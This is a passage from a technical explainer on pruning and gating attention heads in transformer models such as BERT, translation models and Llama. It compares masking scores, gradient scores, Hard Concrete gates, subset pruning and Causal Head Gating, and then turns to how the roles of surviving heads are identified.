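The last step can mean either scoring the remaining heads again or continuing down the original list. Michel and colleagues describe sorting the heads and then removing them, and don't mention scoring them again between steps. They also rescaled the scores within each layer before sorting.

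They could remove about 20 per cent of heads from their translation model, and about 40 per cent from BERT base on MNLI, before performance fell noticeably. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Both figures come to about 58 heads, since the translation model has twice as many heads as BERT base. The share they could remove from BERT varied with the task, reaching 60 per cent on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and 50 per cent on two other tasks, one about grammar and one about paraphrases. Performance dropped sharply when they pruned further.

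Pruning by gradient score did better than pruning by masking score, even though the masking scores for the translation model had the advantage of coming from the same test set that Michel and colleagues used to evaluate the pruned model. The gradient scores came from the test sets of four earlier years. This is good evidence that the gradient order is more useful than an order based on small differences in BLEU or accuracy. It is weaker evidence that gradients are better than masking, because the masking score used BLEU or accuracy and kept the sign of the change, while the gradient score used the loss and took the absolute value on each example. A masking score based on absolute changes in loss might have done just as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

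Later runs also suggest that the 2019 limits were too high. When Choi and colleagues pruned BERT by the gradient score, accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6 per cent to an average of 81.5 with 40 per cent of heads removed. On SST-2 it fell from 92.4 to 86.3 with half of the heads removed. The two papers used different fine-tuned copies of BERT, and the earlier one doesn't define a noticeable loss, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. Still, an engineer shouldn't assume that 40 per cent of heads can be removed without reducing accuracy.

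Pruning cuts running time by a smaller percentage than it cuts heads. After deleting half of BERT's heads, Michel and colleagues measured a 17.5 per cent increase in speed with batches of 16 or 64 examples, but less than 3 per cent with batches of one or four. Choi and colleagues estimate that removing half the heads cuts total computation by about 20 per cent, because the feed-forward networks remain.

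Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German-to-English model at different points in training. After the first and second passes through the data, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the model's BLEU score. A head's low score therefore partly results from training, and a ranking made very early is little help in predicting which heads will matter in the finished model.

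### Following the gradient along a path

If the slope at 1 is misleading, an obvious remedy is to measure it at several points on the way to 0. *Self-Attention Attribution* applies this idea, called integrated gradients, to attention weights. It multiplies all the attention weights in one layer by a number $t$, raises $t$ from 0 to 1, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt.$$

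In this formula, $A_h$ is the head's table of attention weights, $A$ contains the tables of all heads in the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $F$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A head's output is proportional to its attention weights, so multiplying them by $t$ is the same as setting the mask variable to $t$. The method approximates the integral with an average over 20 equally spaced values of $t$.

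In the confidence example, averaging the slope over 20 points corrects most of the error. The estimated rise in loss is 0.62, compared with a true rise of 0.69 and a single-slope estimate of 0.015.

It can also detect some redundant heads. If all three heads of the toy model are in one layer, the path raises $a$, $b$ and $c$ together. Strengthening $a$ or $b$ reduces the loss while $t$ is below 0.5 and has no effect after that. Accumulating these slopes gives scores of 0.5 for $a$ and $b$ and 1 for $c$, the same as their Shapley values. But the method scales one layer at a time, so if $a$ and $b$ are in different layers, $b$ stays fully on throughout the path for $a$, and both heads score 0 again.

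The published head score takes only the largest entry in the head's attribution table for each example, then averages these entries over examples. A head that contributes a little through many pairs of tokens can therefore rank below a head that relies on one pair.

In pruning tests on four tasks, with scores from 200 examples, the paper calls its method "competitive" with the ordinary gradient score. The clearest gain came on MNLI with only 10 per cent of BERT's heads left, about 14 in all. Accuracy was then about 60 per cent with attribution scores and 40 per cent with gradient scores, while guessing among MNLI's three possible answers would get about 33 per cent. Few engineers would use either model at that accuracy. The paper's text and figure caption also label the curves differently, so the plotted results add little to the numbers in the text.

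The method did show that attention weights alone are a poor guide to importance. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while removing heads chosen by average attention weight had a weaker effect. But for BERT base, the method needs 20 gradient calculations for each of the 12 layers, or 240 per example instead of one.

### Adding attention entropy

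Choi and colleagues make a different change. They observed that pruning by gradient score works well up to a point and then fails suddenly. In a misclassified film review, some of the removed heads had focused on the words that showed the reviewer's opinion. They therefore combine the gradient score with attention entropy,

$$\text{AE}_h = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that the head places on token $i$. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. With four tokens, equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The combined score, HIES, is

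$$\text{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\widehat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\widehat{\text{AE}}_h).$$

Both quantities with hats are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the gradient score. HIES gives higher scores to heads that concentrate their attention.

The theoretical case for using entropy is weak on its own. Choi and colleagues object that two heads with very different attention patterns can have the same gradient score. But removing a head takes away only its output, so removing either of two heads with the same output on a text does the same damage there, whatever their attention patterns. Entropy can help only indirectly, perhaps by identifying heads that matter on other texts or become important once other heads are removed.

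Their results give some support for the clue. The table shows BERT's average scores on eight language tasks, with no retraining after pruning. The unpruned model scored 86.8.

| Heads removed | Random order | Gradient score | HIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Most of the benefit over random pruning comes from the gradient score, and entropy adds a smaller amount. Removing the most concentrated heads first scored 66.4 at 50 per cent pruning, worse than random, so these heads seem worth keeping.

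The paper's headline claims are much larger than these differences. It reports improvements over the gradient score of up to 15.2 per cent in quality and 2.04 times in stability, but both figures come from a single case, CoLA (the grammar task) with half the heads removed. The reported average improvement of 8.21 per cent is over random pruning. By the same calculation, the gradient score alone improves on random pruning by 6.95 per cent.

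The advantage of HIES is even smaller across repeated runs. Over five seeds on BERT, HIES and the gradient score differed on average by less than half a point at pruning levels up to 40 per cent, and the gradient score was ahead at 20 per cent. At 50 per cent HIES led by 2.0 points, but nearly all of this lead came from CoLA (10.8 points) and SST-2 (4.2 points). HIES did worse than the gradient score on three of the eight tasks.

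The choice of $\alpha$ makes even small gains hard to interpret. The main text describes tuning it for each task and pruning level, while an appendix describes choosing one value on validation data and keeping it fixed. Separate tuning can bring HIES arbitrarily close to the gradient score, so some of the improvement could come from having an extra setting to adjust.

The evidence from other models is more favourable to HIES. On Llama 2 7B, it beat the gradient score by 0.8 to 2.2 points on average across three tasks, at every pruning level from 10 to 50 per cent. On ViT-Large, an image classifier, removing a fifth of the heads in gradient order left an accuracy of 55.2 per cent, and accuracy with HIES was almost 50 per cent higher in relative terms. Entropy seems most useful for protecting against sudden failure. It requires no extra pass because the model already computes its attention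 weights.

### Recomputing after every removal

Rescoring during pruning can help the gradient score for the same reason it helps the masking score. In the toy model, turning off $a$ raises the gradient score of $b$, measured in the direction that closes $b$, from 0 to 1.

Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, take this to its limit. They remove one head, recompute the scores of all the others, remove the next lowest, and continue. Their score isn't the derivative of the loss with respect to a mask variable, however. It is a product of three average gradient sizes,

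$$S_h = G_Q \, G_K \, G_V,$$

which measure how strongly the size of the model's output vector responds to changes in the head's query, key and value matrices. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so it measures influence on the output, whether helpful or harmful.

Multiplying the three sizes could give essential heads low scores. When a head puts almost all its weight on one token, softmax is nearly flat, so small changes in the head's queries and keys barely alter its attention weights. $G_Q$ and $G_K$ are then close to 0, and so is the product, even if the information the head moves is essential. Concentrated heads, which HIES is meant to protect, could therefore be among the first pruned.

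Guo and Sheridan tested four models, each on its own classification task. The drop in each model's parameter count shows how many heads they removed:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ALBERT | 36 of 144 | 84.5% | 77.8% |

ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in all 12 layers, so removing 3 of them removes 36 in total. It lost 6.7 points after this light pruning, which shows how much the result depends on the model and task. Pruning BERT to 27 heads lowered its accuracy by nearly 7 points and reduced its size by only 22.5 per cent.

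These experiments don't establish that recomputing helps. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random pruning, with attention entropy measured once, and with reversed versions of the entropy ranking and their own. They didn't test their own score without recomputing, or the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. Their method beat attention entropy on all four models, but the two differed in both what they measured and how often. They showed that removing one head changes the gradients elsewhere in the network. A ranking could plausibly become outdated as heads are removed, although gradients can change without altering the order of the heads.

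Recomputing the scores after each removal is at least practical for small models. Removing all of BERT base's heads one by one takes 144 rounds of gradient scoring, while masking would take 10,440 runs with a head switched off. Llama 3 405B would need 16,128 rounds even with gradient scoring, so an engineer would have to remove heads in batches.

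## Learning gates that close most heads

A ranking scores heads one at a time and leaves the engineer to work out which combination to keep. Gate training looks for the combination directly. Each mask variable becomes a gate $g_h$ that gradient descent adjusts, and the objective adds a price $\lambda$ for every gate that isn't closed:

$$\text{total} = \mathcal{L}(g) + \lambda \sum_h \mathbb{1}[g_h \neq 0].$$

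The sum is the number of open heads, known as the L0 norm. At the best setting, each open head lowers the loss by at least $\lambda$, given the other open heads.

### Why gradient descent can't minimise a count

The count of open gates stays the same as a gate moves from 1 to 0.5 to 0.01, and drops by one only when the gate reaches exactly 0. The slope of the count is therefore undefined at 0 and zero everywhere else, so the penalty never pushes a gate towards closing. Testing every on-off setting is also impractical because there are far too many.

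An obvious substitute is to penalize the sum of the gate values, which does have a gradient. But two half-open gates then incur the same penalty as one open gate and one closed gate, so the penalty may not push either gate to close. If the model's weights are also being trained, the penalty can fall without any head closing, because halving a gate and doubling the head's output matrix halves that head's penalty but leaves its contribution unchanged.

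Another approach is to open each head at random with some probability $\pi_h$. The expected number of open heads is then the sum of the probabilities, which is smooth. But the loss depends on whether each head is actually open or closed, and that doesn't change smoothly with $\pi_h$. The gradient can still be estimated, but *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out drawbacks in each method. Some estimates are very noisy. The straight-through estimator, which ignores the on-off step when it computes gradients, gives biased ones. Smooth approximations of the random on-off choice never reach exactly 0, so no head fully closes.

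### The Hard Concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues solved the problem with a random gate that has a usable gradient and still takes the values 0 and 1 exactly. They named its distribution Hard Concrete. Drawing one gate value takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
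3. Stretch it beyond those limits: $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$, with $\gamma < 0$ and $\zeta > 1$.
4. Clip the result: $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$.

Training adjusts only $\log\alpha$, which moves the whole distribution towards open or closed, while $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ stay fixed. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the temperature $\beta$ controls the curvature of the distribution, and that $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ stretch it so that exact zeros and ones can occur. Louizos and colleagues used $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$.

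With those settings and $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$. Stretching changes this to −0.057 and clipping raises it to 0, so the head is off for this draw. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1.057 after stretching, which clipping lowers to 1. All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\log\alpha$ through steps 2 to 4. Clipped draws contribute no gradient, but over many draws, enough land between 0 and 1 to train $\log\alpha$.

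The probability that a gate isn't zero has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

Here $-\gamma/\zeta$ is 0.1/1.1, whose logarithm is −2.40. Multiplying by 2/3 and subtracting gives $\sigma(\log\alpha + 1.60)$. A $\log\alpha$ of 0 therefore means a probability of 0.83 that the gate is non-zero, and −4 means 0.08. The same calculation gives the chance of a fully open gate:

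| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The penalty in the objective is now $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. This sum is the expected number of open gates, and it is differentiable at every value of $\log\alpha$.

Louizos and colleagues designed the method for the weights and neurons of image classifiers. They note that a group of weights can share one gate, so the same mathematics works for one gate per attention head. In a model with grouped-query attention, an engineer could also give one gate to all the query heads that share a key head and a value head.

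### What a price per head selects

In the toy model, the loss is $L = 2 + \max(0, 1-a-b) + (1-c)$. With a price of 0.3 per open head, the totals are:

| Open heads | Loss | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| $c$ and either $a$ or $b$ | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Any one head | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

The best choice keeps $c$ and one of the two redundant heads, $a$ or $b$. This is the right answer for an engineer, and it can't be found from masking scores or gradient scores. But $a$ and $b$ are equally good, so which one is kept depends only on chance.

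Suppose for simplicity that each gate is either open or closed, and that $a$ and $b$ open independently with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. They contribute $(1-p_a)(1-p_b) + 0.3(p_a + p_b)$ to the expected total, and the slope of this in $p_a$ is $p_b - 0.7$. If both gates start almost fully open, both slopes are close to 0.3 and both probabilities fall together. The slopes vanish when both probabilities reach 0.7, but this balance is unstable. If random draws leave $p_b$ at 0.72, the slope for $a$ is positive, so $p_a$ falls. That makes $b$ more valuable and pushes $p_b$ up. Training ends with $b$ open and $a$ closed, though different random draws could reverse the outcome.

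A surviving head therefore isn't necessarily more important than a closed one. Here $c$ survives every run, $a$ and $b$ each survive about half of them, and a head that does nothing survives none. It takes several runs to tell the survivor of a redundant pair from an irreplaceable head.

### Pruning a trained translation model

In 2019, Voita and colleagues added Hard Concrete gates to the heads of English-to-Russian translation models. In their main experiment, they started with a fully trained model and gated only its 48 encoder heads. They continued training the encoder's weights together with the gates, drawing new gate values for each batch. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder couldn't compensate for closed encoder heads. Repeating the procedure with different values of $\lambda$ produced models with different numbers of heads.

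By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, although the objective doesn't reward fully open gates. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the gates. A gate with $\log\alpha$ near 0 takes unpredictable values, so the rest of the model can't rely on the head it controls. For testing, they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable.

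On WMT, a standard collection of translation data, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film and television subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, a model with 4 encoder heads lost 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no attention heads left. These losses may be partly noise, since Michel and colleagues could not reliably detect most changes of around 0.1 BLEU.

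Michel and colleagues could remove only 20 per cent of a translation model's heads by gradient score, far fewer than the 38 of 48 removed here. But the comparison isn't fair, because they pruned all three kinds of attention without retraining, whereas the encoder here had time to adjust to the loss of each head.

Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the model, including those in the decoder. For each pruned model, they trained another from a random start with the same number of heads in every layer:

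| Data | Heads kept | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (full model: 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles (full model: 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned model did better every time, and the gap grew to about half a point as the number of heads fell. Both models in a row have the same design, so that design can reach the higher score, but ordinary training doesn't get it there. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. They cite similar findings for other kinds of pruning, including those in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. Another possible reason is that the pruned models had already been fully trained before pruning began.

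In the last column, a model trained from scratch with 26 heads came within 1.2 BLEU of the full model. Much of the tolerance for pruning therefore comes from the task, which doesn't need 144 heads. The heads that survived pruning, and what they had learned, account for the pruned model's lead of roughly half a point over the model trained from scratch.

### Fixing the number of heads in advance

Hard Concrete gates can't be set to keep an exact number of heads, because the penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the number only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) encountered this problem in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* when they applied the method of Voita and colleagues to BERT. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of open heads from 30 to 11. Sometimes a higher $\lambda$ left more heads open, and no value, however small, kept more than 117 of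 the 144.

The toy model has the same problem. If the penalty per open head is between 0 and 1, the best choice is to keep two heads open, and if it is above 1, the best choice is to close them all. No penalty leaves exactly one head open, and even a tiny penalty closes one head of the redundant pair.

Li and colleagues instead fix the number of heads, $K$, and let training decide only which ones to keep. Each head has a learned weight $w_h$. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the weights to get $r_h$, and in principle it keeps the $K$ heads with the highest results. Choosing the highest has no useful gradient, so a softmax takes its place:

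$$g_h^{(1)} = \frac{\exp(r_h/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_{j}/\tau)}.$$

The first softmax divides one unit of gate value among all the heads, giving most of it to the head with the highest score $r_h$. To choose the second head, the method adds $\log(1-g_h^{(1)})$ to each $r_h$, where $g_h^{(1)}$ is the head's share from the first round, and applies softmax again. The added term strongly lowers the score of any head already chosen. After $K$ rounds, each head's gate is the sum of its shares, so the gates add up to $K$.

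The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. For three heads with weights of 2, 1 and 0, with $K = 2$ and no noise, the gates at a temperature of 1 are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26, which doesn't clearly select two heads. At 0.1 they are almost exactly 1, 1 and 0. Li and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one BERT run with 12 heads, the selection stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the training improved the smaller model. Without the cooling, the method never settled on one set of heads.

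Subset pruning has two versions. The pipelined version learns the head weights on a finished model whose other weights stay fixed, while the joint version trains everything together. The pipelined version allows the cleanest comparison with the gradient score, because neither method changes what the heads do and both took one extra pass through the training data. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, pipelined subset pruning kept accuracy on MNLI above 70 per cent, while pruning by gradient score reduced it to below 50 per cent. With 24 of 72 heads left in a German-to-English model, pipelined subset pruning achieved more than 20 BLEU, while pruning by gradient score left a model that produced nothing meaningful. The gradient method did worse even though it rescored the remaining heads as it removed others. This is strong evidence that choosing heads as a set works better than ranking them by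 gradient, at least when few heads remain.

The joint methods, which let the weights adapt, did better than the pipelined ones at almost every size. Joint subset pruning reduced BERT to 12 heads with a loss of 5.5 points of accuracy, and the translation model to 4 heads with a loss of 4.22 BLEU. At around 80 per cent accuracy, the pruned BERT was about 33 per cent faster and 24 per cent smaller.

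Subset pruning's advantage over Hard Concrete gates is less certain. The two methods did about equally well until fewer than a sixth of the heads were left. Below that, subset pruning did better, but Li and colleagues had to adjust which heads the Hard Concrete gates kept so that the head counts matched. They restored the closed heads with the highest gate values or removed the open heads with the lowest, and a restored head has not been trained alongside the others.

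The straight-through estimator, which keeps exactly $K$ heads during the forward pass, is a good alternative to joint subset pruning. It performed only slightly worse despite its biased gradients, and it has fewer settings to tune.

Researchers now use learned gates to explain models as well as to shrink them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state at one of ten positions in a text and asked it to report which position, if any, had changed. They trained masks that select exactly 32 heads in each of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, or 2.8 to 4.2 per cent of each model's heads. The mask replaces the selected heads' outputs with those from a run on the same text with or without the alteration, which avoids the disturbance that setting them to zero can cause. Replacing these outputs changed how often the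 models reported an alteration by more than replacing those of 32 random heads from the same layers.

### Causal Head Gating

A gate fitted without a penalty is hard to interpret. If a head has no effect on the task, the gradient of the loss with respect to its gate is zero, so the gate stays where it is. An open gate could therefore belong to an essential head or to one that has no effect. Nam and colleagues address this in Causal Head Gating by fitting the gates twice, once with a term that favors open gates and once with a term that favors closed ones.

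The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so there is only one number to learn per head, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The objective is

$$-\sum \log P(\text{correct text} \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a gate between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, called its logit, which is 0 for a half-open gate. Nam and colleagues clip it so that the second sum can't dominate the first. A positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and a negative one rewards closed gates. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that common starting point, they fit once with $\lambda > 0$ to get $G^+$, and once with $\lambda < 0$ to get $G^-$. The two sets of values sort the heads into three roles:

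| Role | $G^+$ (pushed open) | $G^-$ (pushed closed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A head whose gate follows the pressure to open or close, with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$, has an irrelevance score of 0.90. The paper's running text gives the formula as $G^-(1-G^+)$, which would give this head a score of 0.0025 and must be a mistake. Unlike the gradient score, the method can reveal harmful heads, because their gates stay closed even under pressure to open. Ren and colleagues use the same three roles in their work on confident wrong answers.

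To check the scores, Nam and colleagues started with the gates in $G^+$ and switched individual heads on and off. Closing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, closing interfering heads made it more probable, and closing irrelevant heads changed little. These results support the labels only when the other heads have their gate values from $G^+$, so they don't establish what the same heads would do in the intact model.

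They fitted gates to four Llama 3 models on syntax, common-sense questions and mathematics, with ten seeds for each combination. The table shows the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in all ten runs, followed by the percentage that reached it in at least one:

| Model | Syntax | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 / 72.1 | 3.9 / 56.6 | 38.3 / 81.1 |
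| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 / 67.9 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 24.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.7 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.3 / 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 / 68.5 | 18.7 / 60.3 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

On syntax, about 1 per cent of heads facilitate in every run, while about 70 per cent do so in at least one. On mathematics, 18 to 38 per cent facilitate in every run. At most 1.3 per cent of heads interfere in every run, although up to 59 per cent do so in at least one.

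Even on syntax, the choice of heads is more consistent across runs than chance would produce, though it isn't fixed. About 26 per cent of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on that task. If each run had picked this share at random, about 95 per cent of heads would have appeared at least once in ten runs, and practically none in all ten.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. In the toy model, every fit gives $c$ a high $G^-$. For $a$ and $b$, the pressure to close lowers both logits equally until $a + b = 1$, after which closing them further increases the loss. If their logits start at 3 and 1, they end at 1 and −1, so $a$ ends at 0.73 and $b$ at 0.27. The method then labels $a$ facilitating and $b$ irrelevant, and reversing the starting values swaps the labels.

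Nam and colleagues similarly conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Mathematics has a larger fixed core, probably because it is harder and leaves fewer heads to spare. Some of the variation could also come from fits that stop at a poor solution, which would especially inflate the "at least one run" figures.

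One fit therefore isn't enough. Nam and colleagues took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits when they compared their scores with an older method, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. The heads that the older method had identified scored significantly higher than the rest.

Nam and colleagues used a variant of the method to look for heads that one version of a task needs and another doesn't. They posed the same word tasks, such as forming plurals, either through ten examples or through an instruction. They trained a single set of gates to ruin performance on one format while preserving it on the other, using five tasks for training and the sixth for testing. With gates meant to preserve examples and ruin instructions, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to 0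 with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse separated the formats less well, because accuracy with instructions fell to 21 per cent when it should have been preserved. The two formats seem to use partly separate heads, but how far they can be separated depends on the task.

### A more stable result on a narrower question

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report much steadier gates in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They adapted Causal Head Gating to ten models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, to find what makes a model answer a question rather than abstain. Their gates cover feed-forward blocks as well as heads. Most gate values ended below 0.1 or above 0.9, and they report that largely the same components were selected across seeds.

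Part of this stability comes from the design. They fitted gates only to 72 to 87 candidates per model, chosen beforehand from as many as 1,640 components, and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of ten seeds. The objective also contributes, because it can change whether two heads count as redundant. Theirs rewards any increase in the score for answering relative to abstaining when a question has an answer, and any decrease when it doesn't. This reward has no ceiling, so a second head that shifts the scores in the right direction still helps after the first has shifted them. In Nam and colleagues' method, the loss flattens once the model is confident, which makes the second head dispensable.

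The study also shows that a gate's label can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open under pressure to close. Removing these components made the models abstain less often, although the label implies the opposite. 31.7 per cent of test questions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent flipped the other way. The objective rewarded telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so an open gate shows that a component helps with that distinction, not that it pushes the model towards answering.

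### Whether the other heads may adapt

In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no recognisable function. The same year, Voita and colleagues found that most heads that survived their pruning did have one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, suggest that these results seemed contradictory because the two groups were measuring different kinds of importance. Kovaleva's measure treats all other heads as fixed, while Voita's allows them to adapt to the change.

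Wen and colleagues see advantages both in testing a head with everything else fixed and in letting the other heads readjust. Training never prepares a model to lose a single head, so the fixed test puts the model in an artificial situation. Heads may also work as a group, in which case it makes more sense to let the rest of the group readjust. But if the others change too much, the heads in the pruned model no longer correspond one to one with those in the original. A surviving head may then be important because of something it learned during pruning. Voita and colleagues saw this happen, as some functions "drift" to other heads when few remain.

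Causal Head Gating doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the other gates can move but the weights can't. It helps to separate the two kinds of adaptation:

| Method | Other gates | Weights | What an important head reveals about the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking score, gradient score | Fixed | Fixed | The model depends on this head when all the others are on |
| Causal Head Gating, pipelined subset pruning | Adapt | Fixed | This head belongs to a set of original heads that can do the task together |
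| Method of Voita and colleagues, joint subset pruning | Adapt | Adapt | This head was a useful starting point for a smaller model |

A closed gate in the second row means that some combination of the original heads works without that head. In the third row, it means only that the model can learn to work without the head. That is all an engineer needs to know, but it is weak evidence about what the head did before the model adapted.

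When the model's weights are frozen, a gate may have to stay open just because later layers depend on the average value of the head's output, which closing the gate would replace with zeros. If the weights can adapt, other parameters can learn to supply this constant and the gate can close. Some heads that count as facilitating in a frozen model may therefore only be supplying a constant.

To check how much the heads changed in a model pruned with retraining, one can apply the final gate settings to the original weights and measure the loss. If the original model still performs well with only those heads open, they could already do the task together before pruning. If it fails, retraining was essential to the pruned model's performance, and what the surviving heads do now is a poor guide to what they did originally.

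## Identifying what the surviving heads do

Pruning identifies heads that a smaller model can work with, but it doesn't show what they do. Voita and colleagues studied the 48 encoder heads of their translation models. They shortlisted heads that seemed important, looked for patterns in what those heads attended to, and then checked which patterns remained after pruning.

### Shortlisting by relevance and confidence

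The first measure they used was layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the logit of the model's top-ranked token and divides that number among the neurons that produced it, working backwards layer by layer. If a neuron is a weighted sum of inputs $u$, each input receives the share

$$w_{u} = \frac{W_{u}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'}\,u'}.$$

Two inputs that add 3 and 1 to a sum get 75 and 25 per cent of its relevance, while two that add 3 and −1 get 150 and −50 per cent. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the summed relevance of the neurons in its output, normalised across the heads in its layer and averaged over a development set.

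Because relevance is normalised, it can rank heads only within a layer. The rules also ignore non-linear activation functions and split the relevance of a product according to the size of its factors. In the product 3 × 1, the 3 gets three quarters of the credit, although the product would be 0 if either factor were 0. Relevance is therefore a rough guide to where a prediction came from, and it can't replace testing what happens when a head is removed.

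The second measure, confidence, is the average of a head's largest attention weight, excluding weight on the end-of-sentence symbol. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on one word has a confidence of 0.9. Voita and colleagues expected confident heads to be important. In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest, and these were usually confident too. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

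### Three roles and their thresholds

Looking mainly at the attention of highly relevant heads, Voita and colleagues identified three roles.

A **positional head** gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. Every positional head had an average largest weight above 0.8, so they were also among the most confident heads.

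A **syntactic head** follows a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. An automatic parser marked four such relations in a large set of sentences. A head's accuracy on a relation is how often its largest attention weight goes to the correct word, measured separately for each direction. A head counts as syntactic if it beats, by at least 10 per cent, a baseline that always guesses the most common distance between the two words.

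A **rare-word head** points to the least frequent token in the sentence. This definition has no numerical threshold.

The baseline is important because many related words stand next to each other. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation in the English-to-Russian models, followed by the baseline, both in per cent:

| From → to | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
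| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence that heads follow grammar is strongest for verbs and their objects. On WMT, one head finds a verb's object 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for guessing by distance. For a noun's adjective, the figure is 74 per cent against a baseline of 72, so a head that always attended to the previous word could do about as well without following grammar.

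Heads found a verb's subject much more accurately in subtitles than in WMT. Voita and colleagues suggest that the variety of grammatical persons explains this. In WMT, 91 per cent of cases are in the third person, compared with 47 per cent in subtitles, so identifying the subject matters more for choosing a Russian verb ending when translating subtitles. But subtitle sentences are also much shorter, averaging 8 tokens against 24, and the subtitle model had more than twice as much training data, either of which could have contributed.

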